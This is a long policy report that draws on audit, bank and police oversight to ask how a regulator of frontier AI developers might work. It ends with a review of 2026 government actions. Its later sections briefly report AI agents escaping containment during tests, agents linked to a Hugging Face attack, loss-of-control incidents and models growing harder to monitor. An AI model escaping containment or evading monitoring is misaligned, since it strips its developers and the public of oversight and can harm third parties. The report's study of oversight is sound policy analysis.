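The board had little trouble raising money. The Treasury lent it $20 million to start, and the law let it charge every listed company a fee based on the company's market value. The SEC issued its *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2003) on 1 August, and the board sent out its first bills three days later. It repaid the Treasury within the year, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Auditing the Auditors*. About 62% of the companies owed $1,000 or less, while the 1,000 largest companies owed 87% of the total.

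The fee also let the board raise its budget when its first estimate proved too low. In January 2003 the board expected to spend $36.6 million that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Four Top Accounting Watchdog's List*. Its 2003 budget ended up at $68 million and rose to $103 million for 2004, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB OKs 2004 Budget* (2003). A regulator that had to ask Congress for each increase would probably have been short of inspectors in its first year.

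The PCAOB hired from the profession it was meant to police. Three former partners of the largest firms worked out the scope of the first inspections. The inspectors averaged 12 years' experience as auditors, and their leaders averaged 22. The board opened offices in cities such as New York, Atlanta and Dallas to attract auditors who did not want to move to Washington. It could also pay well, since it was not part of the government. PCAOB's *Board Approves 2004 Budget* set aside $48 million for salaries and benefits. If the board averaged 200 to 250 staff that year, that was about $190,000 to $240,000 each, in 2004 dollars.

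The board could also start inspecting firms without first writing a rulebook, because in April 2003 it temporarily adopted the profession's existing auditing standards and promised to review them one by one. Those standards had not prevented the Enron scandal, but they gave inspectors and auditors a common idea of what a competent audit involved.

### Sixteen audits

The law required yearly inspections of the largest firms from 2004. The board wanted to start in 2003, before it had the legal power, and all four firms agreed. It sent 20 inspectors to review four audits at each firm.

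The inspectors reviewed only 16 audits, but they also examined the culture that each firm's leaders encouraged, how the firm paid and promoted its partners, and how it inspected its own work. They telephoned about 50 chairs of audit committees, the directors who deal with a company's auditor. None refused to talk, though the board could not have made them. A few dozen people can therefore form a first impression of several practices at four large firms in about six months, provided the firms cooperate and the inspectors know the industry.

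The inspectors found serious errors that the firms had missed. Some clients had recorded short-term debt as long-term, for example, which made them look better able to pay their bills (Accounting Today's *PCAOB discovers Big 4 deficiencies*). But the main purpose of the inspections was to get a baseline understanding of each firm's quality controls and prepare for the full inspections of 2004, according to PCAOB's *Board Releases Reports on 2003 Limited Inspections of Big Four Accounting Firms* (2004).

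The board did less well with the smaller firms. It hoped to inspect about 150 of them in 2004 but planned its full programme around 91. At first it treated them much like the big firms, which overwhelmed them, and it had to design a lighter inspection midway. Compliance Week reported that the board was significantly behind its required schedule. Still, concentrating on the largest firms was sensible, since the big four audited companies that made nearly 99% of public company sales.

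The law limited what the board could publish. It could describe faulty audits without naming the client, but it had to keep criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret unless the firm failed to fix them within 12 months. All four firms received such criticisms after the first inspections, but the board published none of its criticisms of the four until October 2011, when it released part of a report on Deloitte. James Doty, who chaired the board at the time, says that the firms then stopped quibbling and worked constructively to fix problems. He is not a neutral witness, but Deloitte has described calling clients to warn them, which suggests that publication hurt the firm.

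### An expensive standard

The board's worst early mistake concerned internal controls, the checks that keep errors and fraud out of a company's accounts. Sarbanes-Oxley required auditors to report on these controls as well as the accounts, and the board had to set the standard for doing so. Its draft ran to 134 pages and attracted nearly 200 comments. The draft required auditors, for example, to trace typical transactions from the first record to the published accounts themselves, rather than leave this to the client's staff.

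The SEC approved the final version, Auditing Standard No. 2, in June 2004. It applied to larger companies with financial years ending from November 2004, so thousands of companies and their auditors had to learn the work at the same time. Financial Executives International, an association of finance chiefs, surveyed 217 companies and reported average first-year costs of about $4.4 million. These were mostly large companies with a reason to complain, and some were paying to repair controls they had neglected for years, but the board also came to accept that auditors were doing too much.

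The standard was detailed, and auditors' fear of inspection made it more expensive to follow. An auditor who skipped a trivial control risked a bad inspection report, while the client paid for the extra hours if the auditor tested and documented it. In May 2005 the board urged auditors to concentrate on the biggest risks, but they had little reason to do so while the standard was still in force.

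In 2007 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board replaced Auditing Standard No. 2 with Auditing Standard No. 5. Auditors now start with the accounts most likely to contain a serious error, do less testing elsewhere and can rely more on other people's work. They no longer have to evaluate how management carried out its own assessment. In a survey the SEC published in 2009, the average company's yearly cost of complying had fallen 19%, from $2.87 million to $2.33 million. The new standard accounts for only part of that drop, because companies were also getting better at the work.

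A frontier developer would pay for excessive testing itself, so it would complain sooner than the audit firms did. The regulator might well dismiss the complaint as self-interested, sometimes correctly. It could check the complaint by comparing the staff-hours each test takes with the number of problems it finds. It would also need to act faster than the PCAOB did, since a bad testing rule that lasted three years could remain in force through several generations of models.

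### Did auditors do better work?

The best evidence comes from the order in which inspections began. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett's *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020) reasoned that investors react more strongly to news they believe. Roughly, R = a + b·S, where R is the unusual movement in a company's share price over the three days around an earnings announcement and S is the gap between the announced earnings and analysts' forecasts. A higher b means that investors react more strongly to a gap of the same size.

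The study measures how the share-price response to earnings surprises changed after a company's auditor was inspected, then subtracts the change at companies whose auditors had not been inspected. For the large auditors, the comparison group was 579 foreign companies whose shares traded in the United States but whose auditors were outside the first inspections. Before inspections, a 1% earnings surprise moved the American companies' share prices by about 3.7%. Afterwards it moved them by about 4.4%, an increase of nearly 20% relative to the comparison group.

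The small auditors provide a useful check because foreign companies may differ from American ones in ways that affect the result. The PCAOB spread these auditors' first inspections over three years, so clients of auditors still waiting could serve as the comparison group. In this comparison, b rose by about 28%. But the sample was small, and the result was no longer statistically significant when Gipper and colleagues controlled for fixed differences between companies.

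The rest of Sarbanes-Oxley came in at about the same time and could have had the same effect, but the evidence is mostly against this. The increase was no larger, and if anything smaller, at companies whose auditors had also begun reporting on internal controls. Former clients of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had the most reason to show they could be trusted after the scandal, but they did not account for the increase either.

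The effect was weak after the limited inspections and became clear only after the full ones, so the limited inspections seem to have been useful mainly for what the board learned. The study measures investors' trust rather than the quality of audits, and it leaves out the costs. A tougher version of the old system, in which firms inspected one another, might also have worked. Two of the three researchers had held positions with the PCAOB, one as a research fellow and the other as an economic adviser, though the board did not pay for the study.

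*Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux 2016) examined audits more directly, comparing foreign auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those whose governments barred its inspections. The two groups had looked alike before inspections began. Afterwards, the auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also manipulated their reported earnings less. The extra warnings might only show that auditors had become more nervous, but nervousness would not explain why clients manipulated earnings less unless it also led auditors to challenge them more. Countries that bar foreign inspectors may differ in other ways, so the comparison is good but not perfect.

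The most encouraging finding for an AI regulator is that audits the PCAOB had no power over also improved after it first inspected the auditors. *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality* (Fung, Raman and Zhu, 2017) found this improvement at companies in 55 countries that used PCAOB-registered auditors but did not list their shares in the United States. Presumably the auditors changed their general methods, because it would have been awkward to use one set for audits the PCAOB could inspect and another for the rest. A regulator that examined a few of a developer's evaluations closely might likewise improve evaluations it never saw. But a developer could easily treat a famous model and an obscure research prototype differently, so the inspector should choose some prototypes to examine.

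The PCAOB's own figures are a less reliable measure of progress. They show the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. At the four largest firms, this share was 26% in the 2022 and 2023 inspections, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), the former PCAOB lawyer George Kramer puts the odds of the 2025 drop happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. At Ernst & Young, the share fell from 37% to 5% in two years.

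Kramer doubts that the audits improved so much. Between the two latest rounds of reports, the SEC replaced most of the board and cut its budget, and he suspects that someone removed findings the inspectors wanted to make. He concedes that this is speculation, since the law keeps the process secret. The firms were already improving, and on the earlier trend he would have expected a figure between 14% and 17%. Outsiders can't tell how much of the difference between that and the reported figure came from better auditing. The number of faults a regulator finds depends on how hard it looks, so an AI regulator should sometimes ask independent experts to repeat a few of its inspections.

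### KPMG and the stolen inspection plans

KPMG allegedly sought better inspection results another way, by using a leaked list of the audits due for inspection. The firm had done badly in inspections for several years, and in 2015 it recruited an inspection leader from the PCAOB, one of several people who moved from the board to the firm. The SEC alleges in *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* (2018) that board staff leaked the list and that KPMG partners used it to revise their files. According to Moreno, in *Accounting Firm Settles SEC Charges of Using Stolen Data*, KPMG's results improved substantially, so anyone who followed only the published reports would have thought the firm was getting better at auditing.

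The scheme came to light because someone inside KPMG reported it in early 2017, and the firm then told the regulators. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty. The SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019) also found that many KPMG auditors had cheated on internal training exams, some by changing the settings on the firm's server to lower the pass mark. The PCAOB (2022) later fined the former head of KPMG's audit practice $100,000 for failing to supervise the people involved.

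Courts threw out the convictions of the former inspection leader and three others (Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out*). Prosecutors had relied on a fraud law that protects property, and after a ruling in another case they conceded that they had not shown the inspection plans to be property (King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin*). An AI law could avoid this problem by making it an offence in itself to leak or use a regulator's inspection plans.

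Firms can also prepare for inspections without stolen lists. In *Audit Firm Internal Governance, Auditor Behavior, and Financial Reporting Quality*, Aobdia used confidential PCAOB data to study big audit firms' inspections of their own audits. Partners could often predict which of their audits the firm would choose, and their teams concentrated effort on those. A developer that knew a regulator would test its coding agents every March could likewise concentrate its effort on those agents.

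Most moves from the regulator to audit firms probably do less harm than KPMG's scheme did, which weakens the case for banning them. *Audit firms benefit from PCAOB hires by improving audit quality*, from UNC Kenan-Flagler, describes a study that traced 104 people who moved from inspection work at the PCAOB to senior jobs at the 11 largest firms. Firms with worse inspection results hired more of them and later had fewer deficiencies, though not in the year the recruits arrived. This delay fits better with recruits teaching their colleagues to audit properly than with recruits leaking inspection plans, which would help at once and soon go out of date. But firms with very bad results tend to improve anyway, so the evidence is fairly weak. A waiting period of about a year would make leaks less valuable while still letting the regulator's specialists move to the firms later.

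### The ECB's year of preparation

Before November 2014, each euro-area country supervised its own banks, and many people suspected national officials of hiding bad news about them. Governments then gave the ECB direct supervision of about 120 large banking groups, while national authorities kept supervising roughly 3,500 smaller banks day to day.

The ECB spent the preceding year reviewing 130 banks. At the review's height, more than 6,000 people worked on it, mostly from national authorities and private audit and consulting firms. They examined the files of about 119,000 borrowers to assess whether each would repay and, if not, how much the bank could recover. They then tested whether each bank would have enough capital to survive a severe recession.

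The reviewers cut the value of the banks' assets by €48 billion. They also counted bad loans the same way at every bank, which added €136 billion to the bad loans the banks had reported. Twenty-five banks had been short of capital at the end of 2013, by €25 billion in all, though 12 of them had covered their shortfalls by the time the results came out.

This stocktake gave the ECB comparable figures for every large bank before it had to make any decisions about them. It also gave banks a reason to fix problems in advance, and let the new supervisor identify old problems without looking responsible for them. But it also discouraged lending. Franco Fiordelisi, Ornella Ricci and Francesco Saverio Stentella Lopes (2017) found that banks expecting to move to the ECB cut their lending more than those that would stay under national supervision. A stocktake can also miss problems or go out of date.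 Spain's Banco Popular passed, but the ECB declared it failing in June 2017 after customers withdrew their money.

### Joint teams and annual scores

The ECB could not hire enough supervisors of its own, so it formed a joint team for each bank. An ECB official leads the team, and most of the early members came from the countries where the bank operates. The national staff knew the banks, the law and the language. The leader usually comes from a different country than the bank, which makes it harder for a government to protect its own bank.

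Every year the team scores the bank from 1 to 4 on its business model, risk management, capital and ready cash. The scores help determine how much extra capital the bank must hold. This way, a supervisor can press a bank to improve many practices without writing a rule for each, and Wills proposes the same approach for AI developers.

The European Court of Auditors, which checks EU bodies, judged in 2016 that the ECB had set up the system quickly and well but with too few people. The ECB had not based its original staffing on a detailed analysis of the work, and it depended heavily on national authorities, whose choice of staff it did not control. ECB staff led only about 12% of on-site inspections of banks. The auditors could not say much about whether supervision worked, because the ECB withheld many of the documents they asked for.

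By 2023 the share of bad loans at the large banks had fallen from about 8% to about 2%. Supervisors had pressed for this, but the economy had also recovered and several governments had helped banks sell bad loans. Carlo Altavilla and colleagues (2020) used loan records from 15 countries to try to isolate the effect of supervision. They found that banks supervised by the ECB lent less to very risky firms and more to sound ones. Most of these researchers worked at the ECB.

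The Court of Auditors was more critical when it reviewed ECB supervision again in 2023. It found that the ECB had not raised capital requirements in proportion to the risk at the weakest banks, and that national authorities had supplied fewer staff than agreed. The process was also so slow that scores based on data from the end of 2020 did not affect requirements until March 2022.

### What an AI regulator lacks

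Frontier AI differs most from auditing and banking in its lack of agreed professional standards. When a PCAOB inspector criticised an audit in 2003, the inspector and the auditor had trained on much the same rules. Banks had international capital rules and long-established accounting. There is no comparable agreement on how hard a tester should try to make a model misbehave, or how much evidence shows that an agent can't escape. An AI regulator could adopt the best existing practice on an interim basis, as the PCAOB did, but in several areas the only existing practice would be that of one or two companies.

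A frontier AI regulator would also have less money of its own than the ECB, which charges the banks it supervises and billed them about €326 million for its first 14 months of supervision. The AI Office depends on the EU's budget, and the FRONTIER Act includes only narrow fees.

An AI regulator would find it harder to hire experienced staff than the ECB or the PCAOB did. The ECB could borrow staff from national authorities with decades of practice. The PCAOB could hire retired partners and some of the many auditors who lost their jobs when Arthur Andersen collapsed. An AI regulator could recruit from AISI, CAISI and METR, but all three are small and need their own people. Former employees of the developers are the nearest equivalent to retired audit partners. Some are rich enough to accept a public salary, though they would first have to sell their shares.

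An AI regulator could take an initial stocktake before any of this is settled. One deep review of every practice area at six developers would take about 19 people a year. If that were too many people, the regulator could start as the PCAOB did, with a few evaluations at each company, done with the company's consent. Either way, it should apply the same definitions to every developer. Developers may disagree about what counts as an incident or as internal use, as banks disagreed about what counts as a bad loan. A company that reports few incidents may only have defined them narrowly.

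## How long does one organisation need to reform on many fronts?

A regulator with enough staff would still have to wait for the company to change. Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, took nine and a half years to satisfy regulators who wanted it to reform its governance, risk management, compliance and treatment of customers at the same time. American police departments under court supervision have often taken five to thirteen years. A frontier developer could write new policies and build new tools much faster, but its regulator might still need years to confirm that the rarely used policies and tools work.

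### Five orders for one bank

Wells Fargo gave its branch staff demanding sales targets, and thousands of them met the targets by opening accounts that customers had not asked for. An outside review in 2017 estimated that there were about 3.5 million such accounts. Between September 2016 and April 2018, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued the bank five consent orders, which are enforcement orders that a company agrees to rather than contests.

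*The Real Wells Fargo* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Financial Services Committee, shows that the orders overlapped considerably. In 2016 the OCC and the CFPB both told the bank to compensate customers and hire a consultant to review its sales practices, though the CFPB's review covered only the branches while the OCC's covered the whole bank. In February 2018 the Fed ordered the bank to improve its risk management. Eleven weeks later the OCC and the CFPB ordered it to improve its compliance programme, which involved much of the same work.

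The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist Issued Upon Consent* (2018) gave Wells Fargo 60 days to write plans for a more effective board and better risk management. Once the Fed had accepted the plans, the bank had to carry them out and commission two outside reviews. The first would examine the improvements, and the second would assess whether they worked and would last once they had become part of normal business. The bank could not grow beyond the $1.95 trillion of assets it held at the end of 2017 until it passed the first review.

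### Three years without an acceptable plan

The bank sent the Fed its plans on 3 April 2018, and the Fed rejected them five weeks later as too incomplete to evaluate. After two extensions, the bank submitted new plans at the end of October. The Fed rejected those in March 2019, citing "illogical timeframes" and incorrect progress reports, and the bank said it would need until April 2020 for a third attempt. By early 2020 the CFPB had received four versions of the compensation plan due under its 2016 order and three of the compliance plan, and had approved none of them. A CFPB regional director said the bank often submitted a "plan for a plan".

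The bank was short of people who could do the work. It relied so heavily on consultants for regulatory expertise that OCC staff found it unusual. The House Financial Services Committee's *Republican Staff Report* also blames a lack of in-house expertise, and concludes that the bank was no closer to complying in March 2019 than in 2016. The Republicans' agreement about the lack of expertise makes that finding more credible, because the Democratic report was a political document that argued for tougher penalties.

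Any organisation can absorb only so much reform at once, because the same experienced managers have to run the business, design the new controls and answer the regulators. In 2018 a senior Wells Fargo executive worried that the bank was busy building its risk programmes rather than managing its current risks. Another executive had proposed a single plan to cover the three orders issued that year. Tim Sloan, the chief executive, was wary of giving three agencies an effective veto over lifting the bank's asset cap. His worry was reasonable, but separate plans would have made managers do much of the work three times. The AI Office, California and New York could easily create the same problem for a frontier developer.

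Sloan resigned in March 2019. His successor, Scharf (2020), told Congress that he had put all the work on consent orders under the chief operating officer, and that the bank had added more than 3,300 compliance staff since the end of 2017. That is over 20 times the AI Office's staff, so a regulator's staff can be a small part of the workforce a reform requires. In early 2021, three years after the order, Bloomberg reported that the Fed had accepted the bank's plan.

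### What the limit on growth did

Unlike a fine, which a company pays once, a cap on growth costs it more every year. Suppose a bank with $1.95 trillion of assets earns 1% a year on them and would otherwise have grown by 5% a year. Holding its assets at that level would cost it about $1 billion in the first year, $8 billion in the seventh and $30 billion over all seven years. The bank can end the loss by finishing the required reforms, and the regulator doesn't have to prove a new violation to keep up the pressure.

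Wells Fargo at first expected the cap to reduce its 2018 profit by only $300 million to $400 million, according to *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over compliance issues* (Schroeder and LaCapra, 2018). *Fed ends Wells Fargo's asset cap restriction, opening long-blocked path to growth* (InvestmentNews) reports that by June 2025 the bank had missed out on about $39 billion by one measure. Such estimates depend on how fast the bank would have grown without the cap. *Wells Fargo's seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead* finds that other large American banks increased their assets by between 18.5% and 141.8% over the period. The cost to the public was probably much lower than the cost to shareholders, because customers could borrow elsewhere and the bank could still take deposits and make loans. That made it easier for the Fed to keep the cap in place for seven years.

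The cap also encouraged the bank to rush. Wells Fargo itself had asked for the September 2018 deadline for the initial review. To meet it, the board wanted the reforms in place by the end of July, although an internal auditor warned that this left too little time to check whether they worked. After the first rejection, one director wondered whether the bank had hurried the plans to get past the Fed. In January 2019 Fed staff still worried that the bank's leaders were designing the reforms around lifting the cap by the end of the year. The cap gave the leaders a strong reason to win the Fed's approval, but it gave them a reason to do the work properly only because the Fed kept rejecting bad plans.

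### How the orders ended

| Order | Issued | Ended | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFPB, sales practices | September 2016 | September 2021 | 5.0 |
| OCC, sales practices | September 2016 | February 2024 | 7.4 |
| OCC, compliance | April 2018 | February 2025 | 6.8 |
| CFPB, compliance | April 2018 | April 2025 | 7.0 |
| Fed, asset cap | February 2018 | June 2025 | 7.3 |
| Fed, rest of the order | February 2018 | March 2026 | 8.1 |

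The bank also had several older orders. ThinkAdvisor's *Wells Fargo Free of Consent Orders for First Time in 15 Years* (2026) counts 14 orders outstanding when Scharf arrived in 2019. In 2025 the bank got out of seven enforcement actions in less than five months, according to National Mortgage News' *Wells Fargo fully sheds Fed's massive 2018 enforcement order*.

One explanation is that the orders depended on the same risk and compliance systems, so several could end once those systems worked. Another is that regulators became more lenient. Most closures came after President Trump returned to office in January 2025, although the OCC had already ended its sales-practices order under President Biden, and the bank had to pass its outside reviews. But when the cap ended, Fed governor Michael Barr said the bank still had work to do. Both explanations are probably partly right, and the public record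 doesn't show how much each contributed.

The reforms did not prevent new problems. In September 2021, a day after the bank confirmed that the first CFPB order had ended, the OCC fined it $250 million for failings in how it helped struggling mortgage borrowers, as Euromoney's *Wells Fargo* recounts. The OCC had ended an order on money-laundering controls that January, but by September 2024 it had again found those controls deficient. But the bank satisfied the OCC's 2021 order on mortgages in three and a half years, about half as long as the 2018 compliance orders took. The newer order was narrower, but the bank had also become better at this kind of work.

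### Police departments under court supervision

Since 1994 the US Justice Department has been able to sue police departments that show a pattern of violating people's rights. Many cities settle by accepting a consent decree, an agreement that a federal judge enforces. A typical decree covers the use of force, training, supervision, complaints and data together. A stricter rule on force does little, for example, if sergeants don't read officers' reports on the force they used.

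The judge appoints an independent monitor, usually a team of former police chiefs, lawyers and researchers. The monitor reviews new policies, checks samples of police reports and complaint files, and regularly updates the judge, who decides when supervision ends. The city pays the monitor, who earns more if the job takes longer. In 2021 Attorney General Merrick Garland called for caps on monitors' fees and for a hearing after five years on whether each decree should end.

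Pittsburgh's police spent about five years under a decree, from 1997 to 2002. Los Angeles spent eight years under one, then four more under a lighter agreement. New Orleans spent about 12 years under a decree and Seattle 13. Oakland's police accepted a similar agreement in 2003, after a private lawsuit, and were still under supervision more than 20 years later.

Albuquerque's police department, which came under a decree in 2014, took longest to follow the required policies in practice. In late 2020 its monitor scored it 100% for writing the policies, 91% for training officers in them and 64% for following them. In the next report, in 2021, the policy score was still 100%, but training had fallen to 82% and practice to 59%. The score for practice passed 90% only in 2023, and the decree ended in 2025.

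### Did the decrees work?

Zachary Powell, Michele Bisaccia Meitl and John Worrall (2017) studied 23 places whose police had come under decrees and found that the decrees were associated with 23% to 36% fewer federal civil rights lawsuits, depending on the statistical model. Li Sian Goh (2020) found about 29% fewer killings by police where a department had both a decree and a court-appointed monitor, but no clear difference where there was only an investigation. Cities tend to come under investigation when things are unusually bad, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway, but Goh's comparison suggests that the monitor matters.

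Tanaya Devi and Roland Fryer (2020) reported much less favourable results for some cities. They compared crime before and after federal investigations of police departments, with other cities as controls. Most investigations were followed by slightly less crime. But in five cities where a notorious incident had prompted the investigation, they estimated almost 900 extra homicides and 34,000 extra serious crimes over two years. They think the main cause was an abrupt drop in police activity. In Chicago, recorded contacts between police and civilians fell by almost 90% in the month after the investigation began. Because there were only five such cities, and each had a public scandal, it is hard to say how much the investigations themselves contributed.

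A similar withdrawal at a frontier developer would be hard to notice. Engineers who expected an inspector to read everything might run fewer difficult tests, or stop writing candid messages about strange results. The number of reported problems would then fall, making the company look safer.

Gains don't always last after supervision ends. Robert Davis, Nicole Henderson and Christopher Ortiz (2005) found most of Pittsburgh's reforms still in place soon after the court lifted the main part of the decree. Joshua Chanin (2015) followed Pittsburgh, Washington and Cincinnati for longer and found mixed results, with Cincinnati keeping more of its gains than the other two.

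A reform that takes ten years also has to survive changes of government. In May 2025 the Justice Department abandoned the agreements it had negotiated with Minneapolis and Louisville, which judges had not yet approved.

### How long a frontier developer might take

Frontier developers can issue a policy quickly, as Anthropic's frequent revisions show. A regulator might reject a developer's first plans, but the developer could revise them in weeks.

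A developer should also be able to put a policy into practice faster than a police department can, at least where software can enforce it. A police chief has to persuade thousands of officers to follow a new rule on force, but a developer can change its systems so that nobody has standing access to the model weights, and the rule applies to everyone the same day. Practices that depend on judgement, such as stopping a run after an odd alert, would take longer because staff have to learn that managers will support them.

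A developer could not add specialists as easily as Wells Fargo added compliance staff. The same small team might have to rebuild the containment system, protect the weights and explain both to the regulator. The team would need more time for all three tasks than for one, even if the regulator ordered them at once.

The time needed for verification depends mostly on how often staff use a practice. If a developer handles 300 alerts in a month and a check finds no mistakes, the regulator can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. If the developer releases four models a year, three years without a lapse would show only that staff skip the release review less than about a quarter of the time. Drills and inspections of the records could shorten the process, but a drill can't fully reproduce the pressure of a real launch.

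The evidence also becomes outdated while the regulator gathers it. Suppose a developer trains 100 people in a new procedure, then loses 20 of them and grows to 200 staff within a year. Only 40% of its staff would have had the training. Monitoring that worked on the last model might also fail on a new one. The Fed's second review offers a partial remedy, because it came after the reforms had become normal business. An AI regulator could hold its second review after the developer had replaced its main model and many of its staff, which might take only a year.

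A limit on growth would be much harsher in this industry. Wells Fargo made a profit of $21.3 billion in 2025, after seven years under the cap, while a developer that couldn't train a better model for even one year might lose most of its customers. Developers have paused training voluntarily, but only for short periods. A regulator would therefore be reluctant to impose a long freeze, and the developer would have an even stronger reason than Wells Fargo to rush its reforms. The regulator could more easily sustain a limit on how many agents the developer runs internally until its monitoring passes a review, and this would also reduce the risk in the meantime.

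## What have governments already changed at AI developers?

Governments have clearly caused two changes at frontier developers so far, both involving particular models. In June 2026, American export controls led Anthropic to temporarily switch off two models, and OpenAI made changes at the government's request before it released GPT-5.6 Sol. The European Union has questioned more companies about more practices, but by late November it seems to have taken no further action. Developers made the year's biggest changes on their own initiative after the summer's incidents. Those changes were to training, containment and monitoring, and outsiders have checked few of them.

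### Two American interventions

The US government acted against Anthropic without any law on AI safety. Officials were alarmed by the cyber abilities of the company's Mythos model, so in June they stopped foreign nationals from using its best models. They did this with export controls, which exist mainly to keep sensitive technology away from other countries. Eastland and Cook reported in Bloomberg in July that Anthropic temporarily disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as a result. Anthropic has customers all over the world and could hardly have established every user's nationality overnight, which may be why it disabled the models rather than just blocking some users.

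This is the clearest case of a government changing what a developer did. Anthropic objected to the controls, so it presumably wouldn't have disabled the models on its own. It is less clear whether the controls had a lasting effect. Anthropic worked to address the government's concerns, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. That work may have produced better safeguards against misuse, which would count as a change in practice. If it produced only assurances about who could log in, the controls did little beyond suspending two products for a while.

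OpenAI's changes to Sol are harder to assess, because Eastland and Cook call them significant without describing them. Both companies complained that the government's moves were out of proportion to the safety problems officials had identified. They had an interest in saying so, but the complaint had some basis. An earlier order by President Trump had outlined a voluntary review system, but officials were now intervening model by model. A developer could not know beforehand what officials would ask for, so it could not build the safeguards in from the start. Other developers could learn little from the interventions.

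The complaints influenced policy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped draw up a plan for a watchdog like FINRA, the brokers' regulator, and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis proposed something similar. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who rarely agree, both praised Hassabis's version. After a few unpredictable interventions, developers may come to prefer a permanent regulator, particularly one they help fund and run.

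David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, thinks the government has already gone too far. When the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July, he called it "concerning" and said America was "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models. Moonshot surely began work on Kimi K3 well before June, so its release is poor evidence about the export controls. His worry would be more convincing if such interventions became routine, since each one would delay an American developer but no Chinese ones.

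### Europe's first requests

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, three weeks after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, so he was well placed to know. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) had already reported the requests on the 26th. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen wrote about the requests on LinkedIn the weekend of the 29th, so Mondaq may have mistaken the date of her announcement for the date they were sent. The Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September but named no recipients, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

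In its requests, the AI Office asked leading developers how they secure their models, have outside experts test them and monitor them once they are on the market. It asked the other group, of more than 30 companies, about copyright and training data. According to Mondaq, these companies had neither published the required summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office. Saying that the EU questioned more than 30 companies after the summer's hacking incidents could therefore wrongly suggest that it was examining safety at all of them.

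The AI Office prefers to use informal talks, which it calls "technical compliance dialogues", and will use formal powers where these are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The office has held such talks since 2025 to improve how providers assess and reduce risks. Some developers may well have changed their practices as a result, but outsiders cannot tell which changes came from the talks.

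It is similarly hard to tell whether the EU's code of practice has changed what developers do. Soares reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it and Meta did not. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI set out how its safety work matches the code. A company can match a code by changing what it does or by describing what it already did in the code's terms. To tell which OpenAI did, an official would need to know how the company worked before it signed.

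The prospect of enforcement may also have helped European officials get access to models. In May OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, while The Decoder reported that Anthropic was harder to deal with. A Commission spokesman then said that the EU would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers began in August (IAPP). Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access before then, according to Agence Europe. Companies may give a regulator what it could soon demand, which would let the AI Office gain information with little effort. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to look cooperative while officials were pressing its main rival.

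### The November questions

All the companies answered the August requests. According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Virkkunen told a conference in Dublin in October that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring, and the press named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients for the first time. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying Euronews, says the AI Office sent the requests because it found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Virkkunen was probably describing the August letters, since the subjects match, although some reports treated this as a new investigation.

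She did send new questions to OpenAI and Anthropic only, on 6 November. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that the Commission wants to know how many incidents occurred, what happened in Europe, which models were responsible and how the companies corrected their practices. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says the Commission has also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

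These are good questions, but they came late, 109 days after OpenAI had linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. Between the two sets of questions, OpenAI began rolling out one flagship model and shelved another. The follow-up also didn't cover the whole problem. In October, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, Virkkunen had also mentioned loss-of-control incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators.

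Incident reporting is the practice that European law has the best claim to have changed. Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before the public learned of them (The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The duty to report was then almost a year old, though the Commission could not yet enforce it. By November, Virkkunen was less satisfied, telling reporters in Lisbon that the Commission had received reports but lacked an overall picture and had sometimes learned of incidents from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, which is a problem that stricter reporting rules cannot solve.

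Lawyers also disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents, since the agents escaped during tests and the Act mostly covers models on the market. A Commission official told the press that the rules would not apply during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On this reading, the Commission can ask OpenAI how it repaired its containment but would struggle to require good containment before an escape. A court might reject this reading, so the Commission has a reason to seek voluntary answers before arguing about its powers.

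### Whether four months is too slow

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement were "likely to set the tone for years". Four months in, the AI Office has sent two rounds of questions on safety. In November, The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and several researchers urged EU leaders in an open letter, summarised by Uuk, to follow the questions with evaluations and, where needed, fines or removal from the market. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what developers say about themselves, and asked for the capacity to check those claims.

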